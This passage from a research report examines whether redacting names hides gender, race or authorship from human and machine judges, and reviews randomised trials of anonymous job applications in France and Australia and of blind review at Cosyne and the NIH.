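The most informative word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which pointed to a woman in all 30 runs for ChatGPT, Gemini and the 8B version of Qwen. The redaction merged *Fachmann* (a male specialist) and *Fachfrau* (a female specialist) into one form but left *Fachkraft* unchanged. In ChatGPT's résumés, the merged form pointed to a man. Gemini used *Profi* ("pro") more often for men. Qwen's résumés for men more often contained *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented"), which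 sounds more like a stereotype, but standard lists of masculine and feminine words showed no consistent pattern across the models.

An assistant checking these résumés one at a time would have no reason to strike out *Fachkraft*, because the word's link to gender shows up only across hundreds of them. Someone who has found the link can easily replace all the words for "specialist" with a single term, but would then need to train a new classifier to check whether other words still reveal gender.

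The classifier found very little trace of ethnicity. The words it picked most often were *Muttersprache* ("mother tongue"), usually in "Turkish (mother tongue)", and *Austausch*, as in "intercultural exchange", and both had almost no weight. Redaction might not hide the origin of real applicants, who may list a school in Ankara or a Turkish community group. The profiles in this test were the same for everyone, so it measured only what the models added. The companies have since superseded these small models, and newer ones may choose their words differently.

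A classifier can recover gender from real résumés too. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They matched each man with a woman who had the same level of degree, the same field of study, similar skills and about the same experience, which left 348,000 résumés. A word-count classifier predicted gender from these with an AUC of 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and links lowered the AUC to 0.78, and also removing words like "salesman" and "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made almost no difference overall, though a hobby can be a strong hint about one applicant, as Maryam Haddad's girls' football team is.

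A neural network that reads words in context then scored 0.82 on the same redacted résumés. By the formula above, 30% of a penalty could get through redaction instead of 19%, just because the network guessed the attribute better.

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from online biographies. They then balanced the sample so that each of 21 occupations had as many men as women. A word-count classifier still guessed gender correctly 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%. The list of deleted words was short, and the strongest remaining clues included "women", "husband" and "mother". A longer list would have caught those, but De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it was not feasible to delete every word correlated with gender, because so many were slightly correlated.

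Social media posts, though much shorter than résumés, can also reveal their writers' attributes. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that simple classifiers could often beat a naive guess about the country, gender or personality type of Reddit commenters. How well the classifiers did depended on the attribute and the topic.

### What models pick up and doctors miss

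Models have identified patients' race from medical records in which doctors see no sign of it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at a hospital in Boston and another in New York. They removed words that state race and, from the New York notes, neighbourhoods and other place names that suggest it. The best models still distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

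Some of the clues were medical conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others came from the nurses' observations and wording. Notes on White patients mentioned redness, bruising and paleness more often, perhaps because staff miss these signs on darker skin. In Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. The phrases "very difficult" and "very demanding" were more common in notes on Black patients.

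Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. In about three quarters of cases, the physicians called their answer a complete guess. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time.

This comparison makes the gap between doctors and models look larger than it is. The researchers had chosen four notes that a model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have done no better than chance on these ten either. The best models also had all of a patient's notes, whereas the physicians judged single notes. The study shows that doctors can't easily spot race in a nursing note, but not how they would do with a whole file.

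In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays. The models identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, and did almost as well on X-rays from other hospitals, although radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in such images.

Banerjee and colleagues then tried to find out which feature let the models recover race, but they never found it. Diagnoses alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61, and body mass index with an AUC of 0.55. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC at 0.94 or higher. Training on one ninth of the image often worked nearly as well as training on all of it. Models could still recover race even after a filter had removed so much from the image that the researchers couldn't tell it was an X-ray.

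Models that guess a hidden attribute learn from thousands of files labeled with the right answer, while a doctor or recruiter seldom gets feedback on such guesses. Models can also combine hundreds of weak clues and use patterns in an image that people can't see. A model's AUC therefore probably overstates how much leaks to a human panel, and a test with human guessers can badly understate how much leaks to a model. Testers should use a guesser similar to the judge.

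This also limits human oversight. If a diagnostic model relied on race and misread the scans of Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same scans could not tell.

### Naming the author of an anonymous paper

Journals and conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers, because a name can reveal gender, origin and reputation. Human reviewers are not very good at working out who wrote a paper. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess the authors, and 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess.

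In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to identify a paper's author from its text and reference list, using 2,070 authors with about a hundred papers each. The network attributed 73% of new papers correctly, and more than 60% when given only the first 512 words. Self-citations raised accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

Unlike that system, current language models don't need a list of candidates or many samples of each one's writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models without web access a single text and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of new papers on language processing, excluding papers a detector had flagged as AI-written. It also named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews from ICML 2020, a machine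 learning conference. Nobody had ever published who wrote those reviews, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

Desai and colleagues tested how much of this comes from the topic, which no redaction can remove. They gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, only five keywords about each of 34 papers written by people and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named an author for 12% of the papers, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model was right for 76%. An editor who removed every trace of personal style would therefore still leave the model able to identify most of the authors it recognized from the full text.

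When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. The same treatment cut its accuracy from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private reviews, so style probably matters more in reviews than in papers.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, compared people and models on an easier task: picking a paper's author from five researchers after seeing its title and abstract. Chance was 20%. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, was right 42% of the time when all five candidates worked in the same area, and 69% when the other four came from unrelated fields. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, were right 11% of the time. That is below chance, perhaps because they tended to choose names they knew, so the human figure is a poor baseline.

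Anonymity now seems to protect some authors much better than others. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people whose names it rated as very familiar, and for none of those by people whose names it rated as completely unfamiliar. If the same holds for papers, a reviewer who asks a model could identify many well-known authors, and could also suspect that a paper the model can't attribute comes from a newcomer. Lesser-known authors may lose even their anonymity if the reviewer can give the model a short list of candidates, because Gloire and Mitra found that with five names to choose from, the model did about as well on junior authors as on senior ones.

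A human reviewer has to decide to ask a model who the author is, but a model doing the review may recognise the author without anyone asking it to. These experiments didn't test whether models do this.

### Why not redact more?

Heavier redaction reduces leakage, but it also removes information the judge needs. Parasurama and Sedoc kept deleting the words that were most predictive of gender in their neural network. After they had deleted 1,000 words, the AUC was still 0.78. It fell to 0.72 after 10,000 words and to 0.54, close to chance, after 40,000.

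They gave the same shortened résumés to a second model they had trained to predict who would get a callback. Its performance stayed about the same until the AUC for gender had fallen to about 0.7, and then got worse. By that point the deletions were removing skills and experience as well as hints about gender.

Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the gender classifier after these deletions. Elazar and Goldberg's experiment suggests that a retrained classifier would have found more leakage, so the true figure at the end was probably higher than 0.54. The callbacks may also have been biased, in which case part of what the screening model lost was its ability to copy recruiters' prejudice, which is not a harm.

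The conflict is plainer in medicine, where a nurse can't delete sickle cell disease from a patient's notes just because it suggests that the patient is Black. When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 words most predictive of each race, including several diagnoses, the AUC for predicting race fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. Banerjee and colleagues could hide race in X-rays only by degrading the images so much that they would expect diagnosis to suffer badly too.

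### Recovery is an opportunity for bias

A judge who can infer a person's group doesn't necessarily treat that person differently. The judge also needs a reason to use the information, such as dislike of the group, a belief about it or, for a model, biased decisions in its training data. Leininger and colleagues make this point about their own results, and Banerjee and colleagues write that a model's ability to predict race is "itself not the issue of importance".

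In a simulation, Adam and colleagues took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and randomly gave half of the patients an invented condition that called for treatment. They then made up treatment decisions that favoured White patients and trained a model to predict these decisions from the condition and the notes, with race redacted. A gap of 10 percentage points between the races in the invented decisions led to a gap of 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a gap of 30 points led to one of nearly 10.

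About a third of the bias remained, close to the 31% that the formula gives for an AUC of 0.83. The match may be partly luck, since the simulation used fewer patients and a different kind of model.

The biographies show that recovery and bias can be only loosely connected. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained models to predict people's occupations from their biographies and measured bias as the difference between genders in how often the models were right. Scrubbing narrowed these gaps with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy, even though gender was still recoverable. Large gaps remained in some occupations. The scrubbed model also gave more weight to the word "women" than the unscrubbed one did, which is substitution, but it did so even in occupations with little or no gap.

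*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports a similar result. After scrubbing, a classifier could still identify gender from the model's internal representation 68.8% of the time, down from 90.7%, yet the measured bias had fallen significantly. Balancing the training data so that gender no longer went with particular professions reduced bias more than scrubbing did but left more information about gender in place, so ranking the two methods by a recovery test would have wrongly favored scrubbing.

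A recovery test can't show whether a judge uses the clues that reveal a hidden attribute. To find out, researchers have to change a clue and see whether the verdict changes, as experiments with résumés from Singapore and Australia have done. A recovery test also can't detect bias that entered the record earlier, such as an unfair score from a previous manager.

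## Randomised trials of anonymous job applications

A recovery test shows whether a judge could work out who is behind a redacted file, but testing whether hiding names changes who gets the job takes a randomised trial. Chance decides which recruiters see the names, so if both groups choose from similar applicants, any difference in their choices too large to be luck must come from the names. Unlike experiments that send out invented résumés to measure how employers react to a name, these trials measure what happens when employers hide names. They can also show which employers are willing to do so.

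### The French trial

In November 2005, riots in the suburbs of Paris and other French cities drew attention to unequal chances of finding work. A law of March 2006 required firms with more than fifty employees to recruit from anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. In 2009 the state employment agency, Pôle Emploi, started a voluntary scheme instead. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon built the first large randomised trial of anonymous résumés into this scheme and reported on it in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015).

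J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research network to which the three economists belong, describes the steps:

1. The agency invited firms with more than fifty employees that had asked it to pre-screen applicants for a job lasting over three months. Of these, 62% accepted, which made 1,005 firms.
2. An agent picked out applicants whose skills matched the job.
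3. A random draw assigned each job offer, together with its whole pool of résumés, to the anonymous or the standard procedure.
4. For the anonymous offers, the agency removed the name, address, gender, nationality, photo, age, marital status and number of children.
5. The researchers used administrative records and phone surveys to follow 1,268 applicants for 598 job offers.

Firms in both groups also received applications from other sources, presumably with names, so anonymous résumés may have competed with named ones.

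The researchers counted applicants as minority candidates if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview when names were visible, and about 13 points less likely when résumés were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. This smaller figure doesn't show that recruiters corrected the problem once they met the candidates, because employers hire fewer people than they interview. Firms held as many interviews and made as many job offers as before, so anonymity changed only who got them.

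### Why anonymity hurt minority candidates

Behaghel and his co-authors give two reasons. One is that the firms had chosen to take part. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, volunteer firms that still received named résumés were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as firms that had declined, although the two groups looked similar in most other respects. When résumés were anonymous, recruiters who wanted to give minority candidates a chance could no longer identify them.

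The other reason involves career gaps, which were more common among the minority candidates. Volunteer firms penalised minority candidates less than others for a gap, perhaps because they knew how hard it was for these candidates to find work. They couldn't make this allowance when résumés were anonymous.

Hiding names can hurt minority candidates even if the recruiter isn't prejudiced. Suppose a recruiter takes 10 points off for a career gap, but only 4 if the applicant belongs to a minority. Of 100 minority applicants, 50 have a gap, and of 100 others, 25 do. With names visible, minority applicants lose 2 points on average and the others lose 2.5. With names hidden, the recruiter sees 75 gaps, knows that about 50 of them belong to minority applicants, and takes the average of 6 points off for each. Minority applicants now lose 3 points on average and the others lose 1.5.

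The smaller deduction could have been favouritism or good judgement, depending on why minority candidates had gaps. If they had gaps because other employers wouldn't hire them, recruiters who made allowances were reading the résumés more accurately. The researchers tracked interviews and hires, not how well people later did the job, so their results don't settle this. A line on the résumé explaining the gap might have let recruiters make the same allowance without knowing the candidate's origin.

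The trial doesn't show how anonymity would have affected hiring at the 38% of firms that declined to take part. Those firms were less inclined to interview minority candidates, so they may have had more bias for anonymity to remove. Because firms chose whether to take part, those that declined may also have had weaker minority applicants. J-PAL points out that a compulsory scheme might have worked quite differently. The government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of these results and partly because of costs and practical difficulties.

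Anonymising applications would have needed a large effect at the other firms to cancel out the wider gap at the volunteer firms. If the volunteers' gap widened by 10.7 points and the other firms had as many applicants each, the other firms' gap would have had to narrow by about 17 points. By comparison, a distinctively white name raised inexperienced applicants' chance of a callback by 13 points in Bohren, Hull and Imas's experiment with car-industry firms. The 10.7 is an uncertain estimate from 598 job offers, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 17.

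A pilot in Helsinki gives some support to the idea that it matters whether anonymous hiring is compulsory. The city made hiring anonymous for some job titles and not others, and *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (2023) reports that this increased the hiring of applicants with foreign names. When the city later let managers choose whether to hire anonymously, those who did differed from those who didn't, as had happened with the French firms. The city didn't pick the job titles at random, so the pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

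### The Australian Public Service

In 2016 women made up 59% of the Australian Public Service but only 42.9% of its Senior Executive Service, and some agencies were already experimenting with anonymous applications. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, tested the idea on more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies. Each of them read sixteen two-page CVs for an executive post on an imaginary taskforce and chose a shortlist of five. Chance put each reviewer into one of three groups:

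- the first saw eight CVs with women's names and eight with men's
- the second saw the same CVs with the genders swapped, so that Gary Richards became Wendy Richards
- the third saw only "CV1", "CV2" and so on

Three of the surnames suggested Indian, Chinese or Middle Eastern origin, and a ticked box on a fourth CV identified the candidate as Indigenous. The researchers could compare how the same CV did when presented as a man's, as a woman's or anonymously.

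| Candidate | Change in the chance of being shortlisted when reviewers saw the identity |
|---|---|
| Women | +2.9% |
| Men | −3.2% |
| Minority women | +8.6% |
| Minority men | +5.8% |
| Indigenous woman | +22.2% |
| Indigenous man | +9.4% |

These are relative changes. Each reviewer had five places for sixteen CVs, so the average CV had a 31% chance, and 2.9% of that is slightly less than one percentage point. The two gender figures are one finding, because the number of places was fixed and any place gained by a woman was lost by a man.

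The gender effect was small but statistically significant. The evidence on minority candidates is weaker. In separate comparisons for each candidate, only the Indigenous woman did significantly better when identified, and that result comes from a single CV.

The preference for minority candidates varied widely among reviewers. When reviewers could identify minority women, men were 13.6% more likely to shortlist them, women 5.5%, and human resources staff 41.4%. Reviewers in some agencies showed no significant preference, while those in one agency were 55.4% more likely to shortlist minority men when they could identify them. With so many subgroups, some large differences will appear by chance, so the result from that one agency is probably less unusual than it looks.

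The reviewers were volunteers, who might care more about diversity than their colleagues, so the trial may not reflect real recruitment. Hiscox and colleagues checked this with a separate survey a few weeks later and found that participants' views were typical for their level of seniority. The survey is more reassuring about the opinions people state than about how they behave.

Participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them behave more fairly than usual. Randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because only the reviewers who saw names had a chance to look fair-minded. The researchers asked questions at the end to identify the few people who might have guessed the study's purpose, and excluding them didn't change the results. But the remaining participants may still have behaved better because they were being watched.

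The choice was also hypothetical, so participants could favour a candidate without having to work with them. Hiscox and colleagues accept that they couldn't control for this and say a trial in real recruitment would help validate the result. Some of the measured preference may well be politeness. But the French recruiters were filling real jobs, and minority candidates also did better there when recruiters knew who they were.

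The result probably doesn't extend to Australian employers in general. Hiscox and colleagues contrast it with an earlier study in which Booth, Leigh and Varganova sent invented CVs to Australian employers advertising entry-level jobs and found discrimination against ethnic minorities. Senior public servants, whose employer had just announced a gender equality strategy, seem to have favoured minority candidates instead.

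Hiscox and colleagues describe the likely fall in the number of women shortlisted as an unintended consequence of anonymity. That description fits if the aim is to have more women in senior posts. But the same CV had a better chance under Wendy's name than under Gary's, so hiding the names served the aim of treating like cases alike.

### Ideas with and without a name

There may also be no bias for anonymity to remove. *Blinded by the person?* (Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in a large multinational technology company where employees can propose business ideas and innovation managers assess them. Thirty-eight managers each rated 48 real proposals from 1 to 7. They saw the proposer's name, unit and location on about half of the proposals, picked at random, and "Submitted by: N/A" on the rest. Neither the managers nor the employees knew about the experiment, so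 they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour because they were being studied.

The researchers expected managers to give lower scores to women and to people from other units and countries, but found no sign of this. The average score was 3.35 with names and 3.29 without. Hiding the proposer's identity raised women's scores by 0.11 points relative to men's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.41. The interval is wide because only one idea in six came from a woman, and it includes the possibility of a moderate penalty against women.

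A second experiment makes the result for gender much firmer. The researchers asked 1,543 people online to rate ten crowdfunding ideas each, and randomly attached men's and women's names to the ideas. Average scores for ideas with men's names and ideas with women's names differed by less than 0.02 points. The findings on units and locations don't have this support.

The absence of bias is a little surprising, because the ideas were hard to judge. Managers agreed on a rating in only about a fifth of cases. Gawronski and colleagues expect biased interpretation to do most harm when the material is ambiguous, but ambiguity alone evidently doesn't produce it. Dahlander and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. People may be able to separate an idea from its author, whereas a résumé describes a person. Bias may also appear only when judges have to choose, as a recruiter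 with five places does, and a manager can give every good idea a 6.

Hiding names could also make it harder for a company to connect employees with similar interests. Dahlander and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't measure it.

### Two simulated job markets with opposite results

Two recent online experiments found that employers leaned in opposite directions, and the contrast helps to show why.

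Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, paid "recruiters" to hire people who had done well in a ten-question coding test. The résumés listed education, favourite subject and the results of two questions from the test. When the résumés also showed gender and age, recruiters were less likely to hire a woman than another candidate with the same résumé. Hiding these details removed the disadvantage, which seemed to affect mainly the top performers.

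*The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* describes an experiment with 4,674 people in Britain. "Employees" had 40 seconds to name the colours of words on a screen, each of which was the name of a different colour. Men and women did equally well. Before the round that counted, each employee announced a target. An "employer" then saw the targets of one man and one woman and hired one of them, knowing that the pay-off depended on how well that person had done.

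Women set lower targets than men of the same ability, and a higher target usually improved the chance of being hired. When employers saw first names, they expected men to fall further short of their targets and adjusted for it, but they couldn't do this when they saw only "Player K" and "Player L". Anonymity made women 8% less likely to be hired and cut their earnings by about 14%. Some employers may also have held stereotypes that favoured women at this task, so the adjustment might not have been only a correction for men's boasting.

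The task probably explains part of the difference, since people associate coding with men much more than they do naming colours. The evidence in the file also matters, because two answers from a coding test mean the same thing whoever gave them, but a target of 30 colours means something different when it comes from someone who tends to exaggerate. Most real applications contain both kinds of evidence, such as exam results next to a paragraph about being an outstanding communicator. Employers who hide names would therefore do well to rely more on tests and work samples and less on how applicants describe themselves.

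Earlier trials and pilots had equally mixed results. The review in *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* lists reductions in discrimination in the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden, where the city of Gothenburg tried anonymous applications. It also lists cases with no benefit or some harm, including for women who applied for jobs with the city of Helsinki.

### How applicants respond

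Anonymity can also change who applies. In Boring and colleagues' experiment, candidates chose between applying and taking a sure payment. Women were more willing to apply when the résumé hid their gender and age, while men were equally willing either way. The candidates who did best in the coding test were the most in favour of blinding.

The researchers then truthfully told every candidate that a particular recruiter would not have hired them. Rejection reduced women's and older people's willingness to apply more when it was blind than when the recruiter had seen their gender and age. A woman can attribute a rejection to prejudice if the recruiter knew her gender, but after a blind rejection she is more likely to conclude that she isn't good enough.

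This offset part of the gain in applications but didn't reverse the overall result. The researchers estimated that the people hired in the blind market were at least as skilled as those hired in the other market, and included at least as many women and older people. The jobs were imaginary and rejection cost a few minutes' pay, so the discouragement could be stronger or weaker in a real job search.

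This evidence also leaves out interviews, though real employers eventually meet the applicant. Kim, Kim and Sung (2025) have registered a trial, *The Effects and Dynamics of Blind Hiring*, to test how blinding interacts with several stages of hiring. Its participants evaluate résumés with or without names, and the engineers among them also evaluate code.

### Finding out which way judges lean

Blinding helps a group if judges would have used the hidden information against it, and hurts the group if they would have used it in the group's favour, whether out of goodwill or because it would have helped them interpret the application correctly.

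This is a problem for voluntary schemes, because the employers most willing to hide names are often those that already care about diversity, and hiding names is most likely to hurt minority candidates at those employers. A compulsory scheme also covers prejudiced employers, but it stops well-meaning ones from making allowances for minority candidates.

The average effect can also be misleading. Suppose half of an organisation's recruiters raise women's chances by ten percentage points and the other half lower them by ten. Blinding would have no effect on the share of women hired, and researchers might conclude from a trial that there was no bias to remove. Yet an individual woman's chances would no longer depend on which recruiter read her application. Hiscox and colleagues think anonymity may suit some agencies, but they advise caution about using it across the whole public service.

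An employer can test its own recruiters by giving a random half of them redacted files and comparing the results. Dahlander and colleagues think this kind of small-scale diagnosis may be the most useful application of blinding. The test works well for finding large effects. If recruiters shortlist about 30% of applicants, an employer needs roughly 700 applications from women to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point effect on their chances of being shortlisted. For a one-point effect, about the size of the Australian one, it needs roughly 67,000. Hiscox and colleagues could detect an effect that small because more than 2,100 people read the same sixteen CVs. Most employers will never have that much data, so they can rule out a large bias in either direction but not a small one.

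## Randomised trials of blind review in research

Few employers can show the same application to enough recruiters to detect a small effect. Conferences, journals and funding bodies can do this more easily because they already send every submission to several expert reviewers. They can show the authors' names to some reviewers of a paper and hide them from others, so differences between papers don't affect the comparison. They can also look up years later how each paper did.

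Authors usually don't know who reviews their work. Review is single-blind if the reviewers can see who the authors are, and double-blind if they can't. Only double-blind review is blinding in the sense of this report.

### One conference, every paper judged both ways

The most informative trial took place in late 2019 at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational neuroscience. *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reports that 126 reviewers were randomly assigned to review blind and 119 to see the authors' names. Two blind and two non-blind reviewers scored each of the 657 submissions from 1 to 10. They read a 300-word summary and a two-page explanation, not the full paper, which left plenty of room for guesswork.

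The conference used the scores to decide which papers to accept. The organisers announced that they would use both kinds of review, but they didn't mention an experiment. Reviewers therefore had less reason than the Australian public servants to behave better than usual.

| Who submitted the paper | Average score with names | Average score without names |
|---|---|---|
| Non-students | 6.26 | 5.92 |
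| Students | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| People at top-20 institutions | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| People at lower-ranked institutions | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Men | 6.04 | 5.85 |
| Women | 5.82 | 5.76 |

Blinding cut the score gap between students and non-students by over 60%, from 0.53 points to 0.18. The gap between institutions shrank by about 30%, from 0.79 to 0.54. In both cases the scores of the better-placed group fell, while the other group's barely moved. This still helps students, because they compete with everyone else for limited places.

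The evidence for an effect on students is stronger than the evidence for an effect on institutions. Uchida tested four traits at once, which raises the risk of a false positive. After correcting for this, chance alone would produce an effect as large as the one for students about 7% of the time, and as large as the one for institutions about 18% of the time. The estimates for gender are too imprecise to show whether blinding helped, hurt or made no difference to the women who submitted papers or those who led the labs.

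Uchida also calculated which papers would have been accepted if the conference had used only one kind of score. With names, students were 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than non-students, and without names about 1 point less likely. The 11-point change is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 21. The average of two reviewers' scores is also noisy. When Uchida estimated the scores that papers would get from the whole pool of potential reviewers, blinding narrowed the students' gap only from 12 points to 7.

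Blinding hardly changed the acceptance gap between institutions, because it mostly affected papers that scored well above the cut-off. The conference accepted 61% of submissions. At a 30% acceptance rate, blinding would have cut the gap from 17 points to about 7, so it might have a larger effect at more selective conferences.

Blind reviewers sometimes guessed correctly which lab a paper came from. The review form invited them to guess, and they did so in 37% of blind reviews. They were right in 41% of those cases, or 15% of all blind reviews. When Uchida dropped these reviews, the effect for students was slightly larger. It was about the same among the 83% of papers that nobody could find online at the time. The estimates for institutions became smaller and less certain in both checks. Some reviewers may have recognised an author without writing down a guess, and a reviewer today could ask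 a language model who wrote a paper.

### What reviewers read into a name

A gap in scores could arise because reviewers dislike students, underrate their papers or care about something other than the paper. To tell these explanations apart, Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference in 2024. By then Cosyne had switched entirely to blind review, but the organisers asked reviewers to do two extra reviews with authors' names shown. Reviewers also predicted what each paper's citations and publication status would be five years later. For the papers with names, they rated how engaging the talk would be, how much the author would benefit from giving it and how much the conference would benefit from having the authors there.

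Uchida combined the two experiments in five steps:

1. Compare papers with the same blind score. Blind reviewers saw only the content, so these papers should be about equally good on the page. Any gap that remains when reviewers see names must come from the names.
2. Check how these papers did five years later. If student papers did worse than others with the same blind score, then reviewers who marked them down were using group membership accurately.
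3. Compare the real outcomes with the reviewers' predictions. If reviewers expected a bigger difference than there was, their beliefs were inaccurate.
4. Estimate how many points each belief is worth. For example, one more point for an engaging talk, on a five-point scale, went with 0.69 more points on the overall score.
5. Multiply each difference in beliefs or outcomes by its worth in points, and subtract the results from the gap. The remainder includes animus and anything else the questions missed.

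A single reviewer's blind score is a noisy measure of a paper's content, so Uchida used the paper's other blind score to correct for the noise.

| Source of the gap, in points | Students | Lower-ranked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Accurate beliefs about the paper's future | +0.08 | about 0 |
| Inaccurate beliefs about the paper's future | −0.13 | +0.06 |
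| Other aims, such as a good talk | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Remainder | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Whole gap | −0.45 | −0.73 |

The whole gaps are slightly smaller than the raw ones because Uchida adjusted for subfield and the authors' other traits.

Reviewers seem to have marked students down mainly because they expected their talks to be duller. They also expected student papers to receive about five fewer citations than other papers with the same blind score, but the actual difference was about half a citation. The student papers were in fact 8 percentage points more likely to be published. Most of the differences between predictions and outcomes are not statistically significant, so the evidence that reviewers held inaccurate beliefs is only suggestive.

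For lower-ranked institutions, by contrast, most of the gap came from the papers' content, which blind reviewers also scored lower. Non-blind reviewers expected slightly more from these authors' talks and attendance than from those of top-20 authors whose papers had the same blind score, yet still scored their papers lower. That leaves 0.49 points unexplained, which would be consistent with animus against lower-ranked institutions or favouritism towards famous ones. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, and it would also include the effect of any reviewer aim that Uchida didn't ask about.

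Papers from lower-ranked institutions collected 12 fewer citations on average, but among papers with the same blind score, the difference was only about two. Reviewers could therefore learn almost nothing from the institution's name that they couldn't see from the two pages in front of them. Without the blind scores, an economist would conclude from the 12-citation difference that reviewers were partly right to hold the institution against a paper.

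The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that the blind score captures everything in the submission that matters, although adding a computer analysis of the text didn't change the conclusions. It also applies beliefs from 2024 to scores from 2019.

### Grant applications with the applicant removed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards more than $34 billion a year in research grants. Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists were 55% as likely as White scientists to win one. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) examined whether hiding applicants' identities from reviewers would narrow the gap between Black and White applicants' review scores.

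One experiment used 1,200 real applications that the NIH had reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Black scientists had led 400 of them, nearly 80% of all the applications led by Black scientists in those years. Another 400 came from White scientists and were matched to these on original score and other characteristics, and the last 400 were a random sample of White scientists' applications. Staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details. Three new reviewers scored each original and three others scored the redacted version, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

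| Applicants | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction cut the gap by about half in both comparisons. As at Cosyne, the gap narrowed because the favoured group's scores got worse; Black applicants' scores hardly changed.

The change in the gap was not statistically significant in the matched sample (p = 0.17), which the researchers had chosen in advance for their main test, but it was significant in the random sample. The non-significant result isn't strong evidence that redaction has no effect, because the trial had only a 70% chance of detecting an effect about twice as large as the one observed.

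The reviewers' perception of race probably doesn't explain much of the change. Redaction cut the share of reviews that identified a Black applicant as Black from 58% to 28%, yet Black applicants' scores stayed the same. Reviewers still recognised 87% of White applicants as White, down from 93%, yet White applicants' scores got worse. Reputation fits the results better. Other things being equal, reviewers' scores were about 0.45 points worse when they guessed that the applicant's institution received little NIH funding. Their scores were about 0.16 points better when they guessed that the applicant was Black, though some reviewers may have been trying not to look prejudiced.

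Another experiment put Black-sounding or White-sounding names on grant applications and found little or no bias by race or gender in the initial reviews. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* objects that the researchers didn't systematically check whether reviewers had guessed the study's purpose. The same doubt applies to Nakamura and colleagues' study, because their reviewers knew they were testing anonymous review.

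Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for White applicants' worse scores. One is a halo effect, in which a good general impression of a scientist or university raises the score of whatever they submit. The other is that redaction damaged the applications. The applicants had written for reviewers who would know who they were, and NIH criteria explicitly include the investigators and their environment. A well-known expert in a technique, for example, might have relied on their reputation instead of explaining the method. If the NIH switched to blind review, such applicants would start explaining their methods, and their scores would recover.

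We can't separate the two explanations using this trial, but there is some evidence from Cosyne. Applicants to Cosyne knew that some reviewers would be blinded, and they prepared their own anonymous documents. Blinding still lowered senior people's scores, so damaged text can't be the only reason for this effect in general.

Despite the redaction, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of reviews of redacted applications and named the wrong one in 6%. They recognised 27% of the randomly chosen White applicants and 19% of the Black applicants. Leaving out the reviews with a correct name barely changed the main result.

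Redacting and checking one application took 4 to 12 hours. At that rate, the roughly 55,000 applications the NIH receives each year would take 220,000 to 660,000 hours, so applicants would have to do the work themselves. In *Blinding peer review*, Taffe (2021) adds that the trial left out the panel meetings where NIH reviewers discuss applications and settle on final scores. Taffe considers blinding insufficient and prefers direct measures to close the funding gap.

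### A third trial, with different winners

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, ran a similar experiment with 530 submissions to another academic conference. They randomly assigned over 100 reviewers to see or not see the authors' names, and each submission got at least three reviews from each group.

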